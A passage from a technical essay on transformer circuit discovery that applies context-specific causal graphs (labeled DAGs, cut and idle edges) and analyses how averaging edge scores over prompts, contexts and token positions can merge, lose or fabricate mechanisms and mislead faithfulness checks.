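In the selector, the context $g = 1$ satisfies the label on the edge from $x_1$, because that label contains both $(g, x_2) = (1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The context $x_1 = 0$ doesn't satisfy the label on the edge from $g$, because that label contains $(x_1, x_2) = (0, 0)$ but not $(0, 1)$, so the gate may still matter. Deleting this edge requires fixing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the same value.

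One can then use d-separation, a standard test, to read independences from the remaining graph. Two variables are d-separated given a set of known variables if every path between them is blocked. If two arrows on a path point into the same variable, that variable blocks the path unless it or a variable downstream of it is known. Any other intermediate variable blocks the path if its value is known. In an ordinary Bayesian network, d-separation guarantees conditional independence.

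CSI-separation is d-separation on a context-specific graph. To test whether $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$ in the context $C = c$, one deletes the edges whose labels the context satisfies and checks whether $S$ and $C$ together d-separate $A$ from $B$. In the full graph of the selector, an edge joins $x_1$ to $y$, so nothing can d-separate them. The context $g = 1$ removes that edge. If $x_1$ was drawn independently of the other inputs, it then has no edges left, so it is independent of $y$ in that context.

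Inputs in real prompts are often correlated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ tended to be equal, the graph would need an edge between them, and $x_1$ would help to predict the output even when $g = 1$, without influencing it. One would have to hold $x_2$ fixed as well to see that $x_1$ has no effect. Independence concerns probabilities, but circuit researchers want to find causes, so they can't rely on correlations between activations alone.

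CSI-separation finds only independences that the graph guarantees, but it can miss some. A path may be cut at one edge when $g = 0$ and at a different edge when $g = 1$, so it is blocked for both values even though it is open in the full graph. Pensar and colleagues give examples and recover the missing independences by checking each value separately and combining the results.

### Cut edges and idle edges

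The selector's output is the sum of its two hidden units, $y = h_1 + h_2$. If we include these units in the graph, the labels move. The edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ has the label $g = 1$, and the edge from $x_2$ to $h_2$ has the label $g = 0$. The edges from the hidden units to $y$ have no labels, because in a sum each term matters whatever the value of the other. (This assumes that we read the labels off the formula. Reading them off data gives a different answer, as explained below.)

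When $g = 1$, however, $h_1$ is always 0, so the edge from $h_1$ to $y$ carries no variation. An edge is idle in a context if its source does not vary there but its target would still respond to a change in the source, whereas a context cuts an edge if the target would not respond.

| Edge | Label | Sender's values when $g = 1$ | State when $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | $g = 1$ | 0 or 1 | cut |
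| $x_2 \to h_2$ | $g = 0$ | 0 or 1 | active |
| $h_1 \to y$ | none | always 0 | idle |
| $h_2 \to y$ | none | 0 or 1 | active |

The edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ is cut because $x_1$ varies but $h_1$ doesn't change with it. The edge from $h_1$ to $y$ is idle because $h_1$ doesn't vary, although $y$ would change if $h_1$ did. More generally, when a ReLU unit stays off in a context, its incoming edges are cut and its outgoing edges are idle.

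The difference matters when someone patches the network. Take the clean input $(g, x_1, x_2) = (1, 1, 0)$, for which the output is 0. If the corrupted input is $(1, 0, 0)$, $h_1$ is 0 in both runs, so patching the edge from $h_1$ to $y$ does nothing. If the corrupted input is $(0, 1, 0)$, which lies outside the context, $h_1$ is 1 in the corrupted run, and patching the same edge changes the output from 0 to 1. Patching the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ has no effect, whatever value $x_1$ takes.

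So a researcher who corrupts prompts only within one context will leave idle edges out of the circuit, while one who corrupts prompts across contexts may include those edges. Both measurements are correct, but the first circuit shows what varies among the prompts in the context, and the second also shows what has to stay off for the network to give its answer.

### Several graphs for the same context

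Rabel and colleagues work with structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents plus random noise. They draw an edge from $X$ to $Y$ if the output of $Y$'s function changes with $X$ somewhere in a given range of values. They define several graphs, which differ in their functions and range of values.

| Graph | Functions | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Union | unchanged | all contexts together |
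| Physical | context variable fixed at $r$ | all contexts together |
| Descriptive | context variable fixed at $r$ | only the context $r$ |
| Counterfactual | context variable fixed at $r$ | what would occur if someone set it to $r$ |

The descriptive graph is a subgraph of the physical graph, which is a subgraph of the union graph. A cut edge is missing from both the physical and descriptive graphs, while an idle edge is missing only from the descriptive graph. In the selector with $g = 1$, the physical graph still contains the edge from $h_1$ to $y$, because $h_1$ takes the value 1 when $g = 0$, and the output would respond to that value.

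Their example of a weather station shows why both graphs are useful. The direction set for the station's solar panels normally affects how much power it gets. If this effect disappears in daylight, when the direction should still matter, something must have broken, probably the mechanism that turns the panels. If it disappears at night, the direction wouldn't have mattered anyway, so the data give no reason to suspect that mechanism. The edge from direction to power disappears from the descriptive graph in both cases, but it disappears from the physical graph only in the daylight case.

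The choice of graph also affects how similar two contexts look for the same network. The comparisons below exclude the edges from $g$, which Rabel and colleagues put back into both the descriptive and the physical graph. The descriptive graph for $g = 0$ contains the route from $x_1$ through $h_1$ to $y$, and the one for $g = 1$ contains the route from $x_2$ through $h_2$ to $y$. They share no edges, so their Jaccard overlap is 0. The physical graphs have three edges each and share the two from the hidden units to the output, so their overlap is 0.5. A low overlap between two circuits may therefore partly reflect edges that are idle in one context and active in the other.

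Rabel and colleagues prove that an edge can be cut only if its receiver is a direct child of the context variable. If an edge disappears and its receiver is not a direct child, the receiver's function hasn't changed, and the cause is further upstream. In the selector, $g$ has no direct edge to $y$, so when the edge from $h_1$ to $y$ disappears at $g = 1$, the cause is a change in $h_1$. The rule is probably less helpful in a transformer, because nearly every component can take the output of every earlier one as input. A context variable inside the network is therefore usually a direct parent of most later components.

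They add the counterfactual graph because intervening can reveal edges that never show up in observational data. Suppose a variable $X$ affects $Y$ only when $R = 1$ and $X$ is positive, but these two conditions never occur together. Passive observation would never reveal the edge from $X$ to $Y$, but forcing $R$ to 1 could. The counterfactual graph can therefore contain edges that are missing even from the union graph.

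Patching often does this to a network. If we patch $h_1 = 1$ into a run of the selector where $h_2$ is already 1, the output becomes 2, which no ordinary input produces. This combination of activations lies outside the range of every context. When an edge matters only in such a combination, the patching result describes the network's functions but not how the network handles any real prompt.

Rabel and colleagues briefly apply their distinction to neural networks. In a dense network, every unit in one layer has an edge to every unit in the next, so the causal graph of the whole network is not very informative. Yet for a narrow set of inputs, such as pictures of cats, only some units are active, and people explain a detection by pointing to parts of the picture. Rabel and colleagues account for this with the descriptive graph, which is sparse because the activation functions are essentially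 constant on cat pictures, so many edges vanish. They say that this doesn't necessarily help anyone explain a network yet, and they don't test it on one.

If they are right, a circuit for a narrow task is small partly because the task is narrow. Studying only a sharply defined behaviour, as Conmy and colleagues recommend, reduces the range of every activation, which leaves many edges idle. A circuit found this way may describe the network well on those prompts, but it is weak evidence that the omitted parts don't matter on other prompts.

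### Where networks fit the theory badly

The theory was made for random variables with a few possible values each, and a language model differs from this in several ways.

A trained network is deterministic. Once the prompt is fixed, so is every activation, and the only randomness comes from the choice of prompts. This makes it hard to learn the graph from recorded activations. In the selector, the three inputs determine $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ completely. The hidden units add no information about $y$ once the inputs are known, so a test of conditional independence could delete the edges from the hidden units to the output. Another test could instead delete the inputs' influence, because the inputs add no information about $y$ once the hidden units are known. To recover the union graph from independence tests, Rabel and colleagues have to assume that no other set of functions with different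 parents would produce the same data.

Labels have a related problem, because the definition of CSI covers only combinations of values that can occur. In the selector, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never 1 at the same time, so $h_1$ is always 0 when $h_2 = 1$. With no other value of $h_1$ to compare, the condition for independence holds trivially. Under a literal reading of the definition, the edge from $h_1$ to $y$ would therefore get the label $h_2 = 1$, even though $y$ is a plain sum. Circuit researchers know the wiring and can compute each component's function, so they can avoid both problems by reading the labels off the functions instead of inferring them from data.

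Activations are also continuous, while an LDAG requires variables with finitely many values. Attention weights and SiLU units rarely reach exactly zero, so edges in a transformer are only nearly absent in a context, and a researcher has to choose a threshold below which an edge no longer counts. Even with on/off activations, the labels would be enormous. The last MLP block in GPT-2 small can read from 156 earlier nodes, so a label on one of its incoming edges would have to cover up to $2^{155}$ combinations of values for the other 155. In practice, each label would need to be a short rule, such as "when this head attends to the second name", instead of a list of combinations.

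Statisticians face a similar difficulty with thresholds when data are limited. Rabel and colleagues point out that an edge can look absent because the sender hardly varies, or because its effect is small compared with the noise. They sketch a definition that counts an edge only if a given test, with a given number of samples, would detect it reliably. This leaves a range of edges that the test detects in some samples and misses in others. Attribution scores for single prompts have much the same problem.

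Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn (2024), in *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs*, offer a model that suits gradual gating better. They give every edge a weight that depends on a set of contextual features $z$:

$$x_k = \sum_j x_j \, w_{jk}(z) + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. An edge from $j$ to $k$ is present if its weight is not zero for that $z$. In their main example, the variables are the amounts of various drugs that a person uses, and the features are personality traits. A neural network learns to produce the weights from the features, and a final step removes cycles and sets small weights to zero.

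This resembles the effective network that Arora and colleagues get by freezing the gates for one prompt, since that network is also linear, with weights that depend on the input. But Thompson and colleagues keep the features separate from the variables in the graph, while a transformer computes its gates from the same activations that the gates act on. Thompson and colleagues also state that their graphs fit the data but that they make no causal claims about them.

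Finally, the contexts in an LDAG are values of a component's parents, and a prompt template is not a parent of anything in the computation graph. To compare the circuits for two templates, a researcher has to add a variable for the template. It naturally goes before the tokens, since the template determines some of them and affects the rest of the network only through them.

That choice changes which edges count as cut. Suppose the selector's gate depends on a template $t$, so that $g = 1$ whenever $t = 1$. If $g$ is the context variable, the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ is cut when $g = 1$. If $t$ is the context variable, the edge can't be cut, by Rabel and colleagues' result, because $t$ is not a direct parent of $h_1$. The same function computes $h_1$ for both templates, and the edge has no visible effect only because $g$ is never 0 when $t = 1$. By their definitions, the edge is missing from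 the descriptive graph but present in the physical one.

The same reasoning applies to a whole transformer. If the template acts only through the tokens, it does not itself cut any edge between later components. The network has one set of functions, and each template exercises a different part of them. An edge can be called cut only relative to a context closer to it, such as the state of a gate. Claims that a model "uses a different circuit" for another template are therefore claims about the descriptive graph, unless a researcher has also found the gate responsible.

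### What the theory adds to the study of causes

Statisticians often have to work out causal effects from data in which nobody intervened. They write $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for the distribution $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to a particular value. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the observed data together determine this distribution. Tikka and colleagues show that context-specific independences can make an effect identifiable when the graph and data alone are not enough.

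In their example, a hidden variable $L$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, so one can't tell how much of the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is due to $X$. A third variable, $A$, is observed. When $A = 0$, the hidden variable has no influence on $X$, so the relation between $X$ and $Y$ in those data is causal. When $A = 1$, $X$ has no influence on $Y$, so it is enough to know how $Y$ is distributed in those data. Put together, this gives

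$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = P(A{=}0)\,P(Y \mid X, A{=}0) + P(A{=}1)\,P(Y \mid A{=}1)$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated by passive observation. Suppose $A = 0$ in 60 per cent of cases, and $Y$ occurs in 70 per cent of the cases where $A = 0$ and $X$ is present, and in 20 per cent of all cases where $A = 1$. Then setting $X$ to "present" everywhere would lead to $Y$ in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 of cases. The usual adjustment for $A$ would give the wrong answer because it would use the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ when $A = 1$, which comes entirely from the hidden variable.

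Fast algorithms can decide whether an effect is identifiable in an ordinary graph. Tikka and colleagues prove that with labels, deciding that an effect is not identifiable is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases probably doesn't exist. They instead search for a formula by applying a set of rules. Their proofs assume that all variables have two values and that every combination of values can occur, but the selector breaks the second assumption.

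Circuit researchers have much less need for this. They can record every activation in the network and set any of them to any value, so nothing corresponds to the hidden variable $L$, and they can measure a component's effect directly by patching it. Labels might still save work, since researchers needn't patch an edge in a context that is known to cut it. But they would have to establish the label first, and the obvious way to do that is by patching.

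One part of their method does carry over. Tikka and colleagues represent an intervention on $X$ as a context by adding a switch $I_X$ as an extra parent of $X$ and writing $I_X = 1$ in the labels of all the other edges into $X$. When the switch is off, the other parents of $X$ determine its value as usual. When it is on, the context cuts those edges, and the researcher sets the value of $X$. Patching a component has exactly this effect. Representing patches to single edges would require a separate switch for each edge. In this notation, a prompt and a patch are both contexts, so one can ask which edges matter when they are combined. For example, the backup name movers in the IOI circuit matter mainly when someone has knocked out the main name movers.

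### Whether anyone has tried it

Edges in published circuits generally have no conditions attached. *Query Circuits* (2025), for instance, describes a circuit as only a set of edges. A limited literature search found no LDAG fitted to a transformer circuit, so the correspondence between labeled graphs and circuits is an interpretation that apparently nobody has tested.

Shen and colleagues use a neural network to find context-specific independences. The network takes the place of a probability table. They train it to predict a variable from its parents, then choose thresholds on its output that divide the parents' values into contexts. These contexts concern the variables in the data, such as the guard's visitors and badges, and not the network's own components.

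Labels fitted to a transformer could also overfit, because with enough labels one can describe any set of prompts perfectly by giving each prompt its own exceptions. Pensar and colleagues faced this problem when they learned LDAGs from data, and addressed it by favouring graphs with fewer labels. For networks, one could run a stricter check by fitting the labels on some prompts, using them to predict which edges matter on new prompts, and patching those edges to test the predictions.

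Nikankin and colleagues came close to this in their second knockout test, where they used the numbers in an arithmetic prompt to predict which neurons would be necessary for answering it. In effect, they attached a condition to each neuron, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and the resulting predictions were correct. However, they attached the conditions to neurons, not edges. Their test shows when a neuron contributes to the answer, but it can't show whether the neuron is inactive the rest of the time or whether its output has no effect on later components.

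## What averaging over prompts does to the reported circuit

The standard procedure gives every edge a score on every prompt and then averages the scores. Suppose the prompts fall into several contexts, such as templates, and the network uses different edges in each. An edge's averaged score is then

$$\bar{s}(e) = \sum_c \pi_c \, s_c(e)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of prompts that belong to context $c$, and $s_c(e)$ is the edge's average score on those prompts. This holds however one divides up the prompts, since it only groups the terms of an ordinary average. It becomes important when an edge's score differs a lot between contexts.

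The model determines a component's score on each type of prompt, but the researcher chooses how much each type counts in the average. Someone who generates IOI prompts from 15 templates in equal numbers gives each template a weight of one fifteenth, whether or not such sentences are equally common in ordinary text. Two people who study the same model on the same task can therefore report different circuits only because they mixed the templates differently.

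### Four edges in two contexts

An edge's score is positive if the edge raises the logit difference and negative if it lowers it.

| Edge | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average, 80/20 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |

Suppose the circuit is limited to three edges. If 80 per cent of the prompts come from context 1, the circuit consists of A, C and D, and omits B, the edge that does most to produce the right answer in context 2. If the contexts are equally common, the circuit consists of A, B and C, and omits D, which has a large effect on every prompt.

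The circuit for the 80/20 mix omits B because B matters on too few prompts. An edge that scores $s$ in a context that makes up a share $\pi$ of the prompts, and zero elsewhere, has an average score of $\pi s$. It enters the circuit only if this average exceeds the cutoff $t$, so $\pi$ must be more than $t/s$. Here C sets the cutoff at 0.3, and B enters once context 2 makes up more than 30 per cent of the prompts. An edge that scores ten times the cutoff needs a share of just more than 10 per cent. A larger circuit has a lower cutoff, so it omits fewer rare mechanisms.

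The 50/50 mix loses D because D's positive and negative scores cancel. In the usual method, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes it, researchers average the scores and then keep the edges with the largest absolute values. Using absolute values means they can keep an edge that lowers the logit difference on most prompts, as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit do, but it doesn't help with D, whose average is already zero.

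Contexts also count for more if their scores are larger. Wu and colleagues point out that, for gradient-based methods, averaging the scores is equivalent to scoring the prompts' summed metric, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Prompts on which the model's output strongly favors the right answer therefore tend to influence the circuit more than prompts on which it barely does. Dividing each prompt's metric by the size of this preference could even out their influence, though prompts with a tiny preference might then dominate.

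### Why a faithfulness check can miss this

Researchers usually test a circuit on new prompts with the same mix of contexts. Let $Q_c$ be the strength of the behaviour in context $c$, meaning the full model's average logit difference minus that of the fully ablated model. If one averages the logit differences over all prompts before dividing, the circuit's overall faithfulness is

$$f = \sum_c w_c f_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{\pi_c Q_c}{\sum_k \pi_k Q_k}$$

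where $f_c$ is its faithfulness in context $c$. If the behaviour is equally strong in every context, the weights are simply the shares. A circuit that works perfectly on 80 per cent of prompts and is useless on the rest then scores 0.8, which according to Rai and colleagues is a common pass mark. If the behaviour is half as strong on the remaining prompts, the same circuit scores 0.89. If it is twice as strong there, the circuit scores 0.67 and fails.

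The four edges give a worse result. If their effects are additive, the full model's behaviour has a strength of 2.1 in context 1 and 0.5 in context 2.

| Mix | Circuit | Faithfulness in context 1 | Faithfulness in context 2 | Overall faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | A, C, D | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |
| 50/50 | A, B, C | 0.62 | 2.6 | 1 |

The 80/20 circuit passes comfortably, although in context 2 it pushes the logit difference in the wrong direction. The 50/50 circuit's logit difference is 0.8 too low in context 1 and 0.8 too high in context 2, but it gets a perfect score because these errors cancel.

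That cancellation results from how the circuit is selected. When effects add up, a circuit's average error is the sum of the averaged scores of the edges it omits, and the standard procedure omits the edges whose averages are closest to zero. Checking average faithfulness therefore repeats the averaging that caused the mistake. Effects in a real network don't simply add up, so the errors won't cancel exactly, but the check has the same weakness. Measuring faithfulness separately in each context would reveal the problem, if one knows what the contexts are.

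### Paths that no prompt uses

Averaging can also combine edges that are never used on the same prompt. Suppose that in context 1 a component M reads from U and passes its result directly to the output, while in context 2 M reads from the token embeddings and passes its result to V. If both contexts are common enough, the reported circuit includes the edge from U to M and the edge from M to V. It then contains a path from U through M to V that no prompt uses.

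In this example the circuit shows four routes through M, but only two are real. With ten contexts, each with its own sender and receiver, it would show 100 routes, of which only ten would be real.

People usually explain a circuit by following its paths. The account of the IOI circuit, for instance, is a chain from the duplicate token heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Such an account needs evidence that the model uses every link in the chain on the same prompts, and averaging each edge's score over prompts doesn't provide it.

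Faithfulness doesn't provide it either, because the test ablates only what is outside the circuit. In context 1, nothing that matters flows from M to V, so keeping that edge does no harm. A direct test would be to change U's output only along the path through M to V and check whether the answer changes. Miller and colleagues call this branch ablation, and note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical to evaluate a whole circuit this way. Testing one suspicious path takes much less computation, and checking whether both edges score highly on the same prompts takes even less. If they never do, the path is probably an artefact. High scores on the same prompt don't prove that the path matters, though, because the two edges can matter separately.

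A labeled graph could record that the edge from U to M vanishes in context 2 and that the edge from M to V vanishes in context 1. The path from U through M to V would then appear in the full graph but not in the graph for either context.

### Other ways to combine the scores

Instead of taking a signed average, one can average the absolute values of the scores, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. One can also take the union, which contains every edge that matters on at least one prompt, or keep only the edges that matter on some minimum share of prompts. The table applies these rules to the four edges, counting an edge as present on a prompt if its absolute score there is at least 0.25.

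| Rule | Circuit, 80/20 mix | Circuit, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average, top three | A, C, D | A, B, C |
| Average of absolute values, top three | A, C, D | A, B, D |
| Union | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Present on at least 30 per cent of prompts | A, C, D | A, B, C, D |

Averaging absolute values always keeps D, but still loses B when context 2 is rare. It also gives up the main advantage of averaging, which is that random errors cancel. Suppose the scores of an edge with no effect scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its ordinary average would be close to zero, but its average absolute score would be about 0.32. With the same noise, edge C's average absolute score would be about 0.40, so the gap between a weak edge and an irrelevant one would shrink from 0.3 to less than 0.1.

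The union of the per-prompt circuits includes every edge that passes the threshold on at least one prompt, even if it passes by chance. If random error lifts an irrelevant edge over the threshold on 1 per cent of prompts, the chance that this happens at least once in 500 independent prompts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99 per cent. At that error rate, the union would include nearly every edge in the network.

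Requiring a minimum share of prompts removes such accidents, but it also removes rare mechanisms. Its advantage is that the researcher must state how rare a mechanism can be before the circuit leaves it out, whereas with ordinary averaging that limit depends on the scores and differs for every edge. Filtering out edges with unstable scores, which worked well in the BlackboxNLP competition, is the most drastic option. With the 50/50 mix, a strict enough filter would keep only C, the weakest of the four edges, because only its score is the same on every prompt.

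The best rule depends on the purpose. A union is suited to finding what the model might use on some prompt, and a minimum share to finding a common core. Published comparisons of these rules seem to be rare. Every rule returns a single set of edges without recording which contexts each edge belongs to, so none of them solves the problem of false paths. Avoiding false paths requires separating the prompts before combining their scores, or recording the conditions under which each edge applies.

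### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a model uses for a task, so it is hard to tell whether averaging has merged some of them. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing two tasks in one dataset, drawn from IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains. In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names.

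For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit from 600 prompts of one task, one from 600 prompts of the other, and one from 300 prompts of each. They scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5 per cent. Then they measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task, keeping the two tasks apart. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
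|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

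Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent are in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, not a new mechanism that serves both tasks. Across all the models, methods and mixes that Rai and colleagues tried, between 88 and 99 per cent of a mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits.

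These figures also suggest that the circuits were larger than necessary. All three are the same size, so the mixed circuit includes only about 43 per cent of the addition circuit (28 plus 15), but it is just as faithful on addition. Each circuit contains 5 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly one million edges, or about 50,000, which was apparently enough for both tasks. In a much smaller circuit, the two tasks would have fewer edges to share, and averaging might lose one of them instead of merging both.

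EAP-IG gave the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair. These include only one pair for GPT-2 small and three for Qwen2.5 7B, because those models were too inaccurate on the other tasks. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, but when single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-2 small, where the sequence completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI and the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Patching every edge directly gave a similar result for this pair.

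With the cruder EAP scores, the pattern appeared in only seven of nine cases. One exception was entity binding and IOI in Llama, where each single-task circuit already worked about as well on the other task as the mixed circuit did, so there was nothing to separate. The other was addition and entity binding, also in Llama. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging had in effect lost a mechanism that half of the prompts used. Yet the mixed circuit contained about 73 per cent of the edges in the entity binding circuit, compared with 51 per cent of those in the addition circuit, so it must have been missing a few edges that entity binding needs. A mixed circuit can therefore contain most of a task circuit's edges without preserving the task's mechanism.

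Rai and colleagues also varied the mix in steps of 10 percentage points, which gives some idea of how rare a mechanism can be before averaging loses it. They compared each mixed circuit with one found on the task alone. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit did 88 per cent as well on IOI when IOI made up 30 per cent of the prompts, and equally well at 40 per cent. In Llama, with EAP-IG, the circuits from intermediate mixes performed about as well on each task as that task's own circuit. So in circuits this large, a mechanism that the model uses on a sizeable minority of prompts will often survive averaging. The experiment didn't cover shares below 10 per cent, where losses are more likely, and Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may recover such mechanisms only in part.

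Two unrelated tasks are an extreme case. Prompts from one task probably share more of their processing, so averaging over them should merge fewer distinct mechanisms. Rai and colleagues examine the separate question of how often averaging merges mechanisms within an ordinary task by testing circuits across variants of the same task.

### Averaging over token positions

Most automatic methods also combine scores within each prompt. They treat an attention head as one node across all token positions and sum each edge's scores over those positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this has the same consequences as combining scores across contexts.

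When scores are summed across positions, an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Summing also favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a larger effect at one. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position.

To measure how much this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways. In one, they summed the absolute scores over all positions and prompts. In the other, they summed each prompt's signed scores over its positions before taking absolute values. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings, but by only 3.9 per cent when they applied the same rule to different subsets of the prompts, so the choice of prompts explains little of the difference. A similar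 comparison for the bias towards edges with many small effects gave 17.5 per cent against 3.6 per cent.

Both rankings take absolute values before adding across prompts, so this experiment measures only cancellation within single prompts, which would happen even if the model handled every prompt the same way. Cancellation between prompts, which Haklay and colleagues say earlier researchers had already noticed, is an additional effect.

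Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) addresses this problem by giving every component a separate node at each token position. Because attention moves information between positions, the graph then needs edges between positions. To score such an edge, PEAP replaces one of a head's query, key or value vectors with the corresponding vector from the corrupted prompt and recomputes the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the metric, as in ordinary EAP.

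Averaging scores by token position works directly only if every prompt has the same layout. In one of Haklay and colleagues' tasks, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a later year. If another prompt is about the Black Plague, everything after the subject shifts by at least one token, so the fifth position holds a different part of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject and the starting year, and call the list of spans a schema. They add up the scores within each span, then average each span's total over prompts. They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply schemas. These worked about as well as schemas written by people, provided that Claude was told which tokens most affected the studied model's answer.

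They tested the method on GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B with three tasks: IOI, the task with years, and sentences in which a gender stereotype misleads the model about whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how often a circuit predicted the same next word as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than ordinary ones, and the difference was several powers of ten for GPT-2 small on the task with years.

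Part of this saving comes from how edges are counted. An ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position, even if the edge matters at only one. But this is also a flaw in the ordinary circuit, which includes a great deal that the model doesn't need.

PEAP removes only one of the two averages. It still averages over prompts within each span, so it can still lose a rare mechanism or merge two common ones. However, the schema forces some separation because its spans must come in the same order in every prompt. If a schema labels the two names in an IOI prompt by role, prompts that mention the giver first need a different schema from prompts that mention the receiver first, so the two groups get separate circuits.

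### How much faithfulness varies between prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small varies widely from prompt to prompt. They measured faithfulness by dividing the circuit's logit difference on each prompt by the full model's. The circuit did well on average, but scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Scores were consistently higher for prompts that mention the giver first. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in another model also did much better on some prompts than on others.

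Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's faithfulness scores should have a low variance as well as a high mean. Otherwise the average may partly reflect very high scores offsetting very low ones, as with the four edges above.

Wu and colleagues reply that the most extreme scores are weak evidence of a circuit's quality. If averaging caused these scores, they should disappear when each prompt gets its own circuit. They tested this on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and the scores still varied widely. They define a circuit's error as the distance of its faithfulness from 1. Most prompts from one template had a low error, but one prompt had an error of about 20.

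Their explanation is that faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the strength of the full model's behaviour, which is almost zero on some prompts. Suppose a circuit misses the full model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in probability, by 0.05. The error is 0.1 if the full model's preference is 0.5, but 20 if it is 0.0025. In their data, the largest errors occurred where the behaviour was weakest, even though the gap itself tended to be smaller there. These trends were largely consistent across templates in three tasks and two small models, including when they averaged the scores within each template.

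Scores on single prompts also varied erratically with circuit size. On the prompt with the error of 20, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27, but adding more edges raised the error to around 80 before it fell again. To reduce this noise, for each circuit size Wu and colleagues mostly used the largest error found at that size or any larger size. The trends were still visible without this adjustment, though less clearly.

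Small denominators can't be the full explanation, because the ratio would stay the same if the gap shrank in proportion to the behaviour. To explain why it doesn't, Wu and colleagues looked at how the edge scores are distributed, using a refined version of EAP-IG that weights the slope at each point of the path by how far the activation moves there. With this method, if a set of edges together carries everything from the input to the output, their scores add up to the strength of the behaviour. On prompts where the behaviour is weak, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the many minor edges contribute almost as much as they normally do. A circuit of fixed size therefore misses a larger share of the total on those prompts, but the total is very small, and Wu and colleagues regard this as largely harmless.

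Weak behaviour seems to explain the scores in the thousands of per cent, but it is less clear that it explains the rest of what Miller and colleagues found. A few outliers can't produce a spread of 50 percentage points in the middle half of the prompts, and weak behaviour doesn't obviously explain why one order of names should score consistently higher than the other.

In another example, Wu and colleagues found one circuit on the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another on "The teachers the parent". On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a probability 0.07 higher. The circuit from the senators prompt gave the right form a probability 0.22 lower than the wrong one. The two circuits had an overlap of only 0.13. This is a single pair, picked to illustrate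 the danger, but the scores are differences in probability, so a small denominator can't have inflated them.

The disagreement extends to how to calculate the average. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided, which gave 87 per cent for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit when they divided on each prompt and then averaged. Wu and colleagues recommend averaging first, because it gives little weight to prompts on which the behaviour is weak and matches the way researchers combine edge scores.

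Averaging first prevents a few prompts from dominating the result. But it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which is how the circuit of A, B and C got a perfect score, and it gives very little weight to contexts where the behaviour is both rare and weak. It would be safer to report the unnormalized absolute gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's on each prompt, and to average it separately for each template. For the circuit of A, B and C, that gap is 0.8 in both contexts.

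## Tracing a circuit for each prompt and grouping the results

Researchers can find a circuit for each prompt, check whether the circuits fall into groups, and then summarise each group, rather than averaging across prompts first. However, a circuit found from one prompt is noisier and doesn't show how the model handles any other prompt.

### Why a head attends where it does

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for a single prompt by working out why each attention head attended where it did. Their method, ACC++, improves on the earlier attention-causal communication (ACC). It covers how the attention weights arise, which Arora and colleagues leave out by freezing those weights.

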